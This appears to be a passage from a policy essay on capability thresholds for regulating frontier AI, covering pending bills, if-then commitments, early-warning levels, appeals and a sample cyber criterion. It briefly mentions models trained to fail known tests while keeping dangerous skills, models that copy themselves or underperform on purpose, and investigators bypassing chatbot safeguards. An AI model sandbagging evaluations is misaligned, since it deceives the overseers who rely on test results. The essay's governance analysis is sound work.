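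Other bills focus on disclosure and audits. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act combines a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations with transparency duties, independent audits and security tests, according to De Mooy. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Senator Maria Cantwell's October framework includes a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). General duties are easier to agree on than thresholds. Australia's government announced mandatory rules for frontier developers on 10 November but had not decided which models the rules would cover, according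 to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but that President Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 members of the House. Lau and colleagues put the Democrats at 56 senators and at least 259 representatives, so a bill might need 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, expects that only another shocking incident would produce such a majority, and urges people to draft good laws before it happens. A threshold written in the week after a disaster would probably be vague or badly chosen.

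### If-then commitments and early warnings

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a specific step if a model reaches a specific capability level. Developers have used them for several years. In a later edition of its survey, METR counted twelve companies with published safety policies, most of which define dangerous capability levels and compare them with test results. Such commitments can affect releases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. It also says that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its standards.

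A government could make the same kind of promise about its own response. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve had to summon bank executives at short notice. Under an if-then plan, banks would already have known what to do when a model passed a certain test, including which systems to check first and whom to call.

Some preparations take too long to begin when a model reaches the level for action, so officials need a lower level that serves as a warning. If ability grows at a steady rate, they can work out where to put it:

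warning level = action level ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

Suppose officials plan to act when a model can complete a cyberattack that would take a human expert eight hours. If a utility needs nine months to prepare, and the length of attack that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, the warning level should be 8 ÷ 2^(9/4.7), or about 2.1 hours. If the doubling time fell to four months, the warning level would have to be about 1.7 hours.

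Real progress is less even, as the sudden jump in results on UK AISI's hardest range showed. Officials therefore need tests from easy to very hard, and need to run them often enough that a model can't pass both levels between rounds.

A low first level can also spare small developers a lot of work. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for companies whose models are well behind the leaders, uses cheap tests to check, among other things, whether a model scores substantially below human experts and the best models of early 2024. A company whose model stays below these "pre-hazard" thresholds can put off the more expensive tests. A public version would help small developers of closed models, who have few ways to find out whether a government review might apply to them.

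Whoever makes an if-then commitment may later want to escape it. A company can rewrite its policy before a launch. Officials who had promised to warn utilities might fear a fall in share prices and question the test result instead of issuing the warning, much as WHO officials worried about the economic effects of declaring an emergency. Publishing the test results would make such commitments harder to escape.

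### What precision costs

Precise limits encourage companies to aim just below them. In the 1990s, American companies could generally export mass-market software with encryption keys of up to 40 bits, so browser makers supplied a weaker version abroad. In 2015, long after the government had relaxed the rules, researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using this weaker encryption. An AI developer could train a model to fail the tasks in a known test while leaving most of its dangerous skill intact. Keeping the tasks secret makes this difficult, especially if testers replace them regularly and the public criterion describes a broad ability.

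Precise rules also go out of date. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that a system for approving models would need a new statute, and warns that agencies may write rules too slowly to keep pace with AI. One solution is to update different parts of the criteria at different speeds. Congress could name the harms, since these change slowly. An agency could revise the ability threshold twice a year, and testers could change the tasks whenever they became too easy for new models. A fixed review date would stop officials from leaving an old threshold in place simply because nobody had time to look at it.

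A third problem is that a list of risks can leave out serious harms. MeriTalk's summary of the American AI Security Act does not mention loss of control or conventional explosives. Yet MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that government investigators who bypassed chatbots' safeguards in spring 2026 got usable help planning an explosives attack. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes one way to leave room for additions to a list. The company fully tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. It puts other possible dangers, such as models that copy themselves or deliberately underperform, in a research category while it develops tests for them.

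Officials will still face dangers that aren't on any list, so they need a power to act outside the published criteria. They might use it routinely, because it is easier than following the rules. A law could limit each use to 14 days, require written reasons within two days, and require officials either to add the new harm to the list or to drop the restriction. Under those limits, Anthropic would have received an explanation by 14 June 2026, and the controls on Fable 5 would have ended by 26 June unless officials had found another legal basis.

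Developers also need a way to challenge a decision. De Mooy would let them appeal to a different government authority, which can happen after officials have acted, whereas Anthropic's draft requires a judge to agree before officials act. An appeal suits cyber risks better because a few days' delay could let attackers copy what they need, but it has to be fast to help the developer.

Clear criteria may also help a restriction survive in court. In the 1990s, the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein challenged the licensing of his encryption program, and a federal district court agreed that software could be protected speech. Mark and Scher believe the US Constitution's protection of speech probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights, and that courts would probably allow the government to require approval before release. They expect the outcome to depend heavily on how specific the rules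 are.

### A sample cyber criterion

The following criterion is an illustration that combines several of these ideas. No government has proposed it, and its numbers are examples.

| Part | Draft wording | Words still open to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | A cyberattack that cuts off electricity, water, hospital care or payments for at least 100,000 people for more than 24 hours | "Cuts off", if a service slows down but does not stop |
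| Capability | With safeguards off and no human help, the model can take control of a defended company network. It starts without login details, and the attack would take a skilled expert at least eight hours | "Defended"; "skilled" |
| Evidence | The model succeeds in at least 6 of 40 attempts, each with a budget of $500, on a secret test network that an outside assessor accepts as realistic | "Realistic" |
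| Action | Officials warn operators when any model can complete a two-hour attack. At eight hours, the developer gives operators of essential services access for 60 days before general release. Officials may shorten this period if safeguards reliably stop the attack. They give written reasons within 30 days, and the developer may appeal | "Essential"; "reliably" |
| Review date | Officials publish a revised criterion by 1 July 2027 and every six months after that. If they miss a date, the old version lapses 90 days later | None in the dates, though officials could republish the old text without a serious review |

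The rule of 6 successes in 40 comes from the earlier example, where it kept both false alarms and misses rare. The 60 days of access would help operators install patches, but a utility that needs nine months would have to start at the two-hour warning.

Mythos Preview would not have met this criterion on the evidence UK AISI published in April 2026, because it started inside the simulated network and faced no active defenders. GPT-5.6 Sol would not have met it on UK AISI's hardest range either. Officials who wanted to limit its release in June would therefore have needed a lower threshold or the residual power.

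GPT-6 Astra would be a closer case. It solved that range in all 11 attempts that ran to the end, more than the six successes required. If experts agreed that the attack would take a person at least eight hours, the main dispute would be over whether the range counted as "defended". It had no security team, and the misconfigured router had given the model extra access. OpenAI could argue that a defended network has people watching it, while officials could reply that many small hospitals have nobody watching theirs. They could settle the argument by fixing the router, adding a security team and running the test again.
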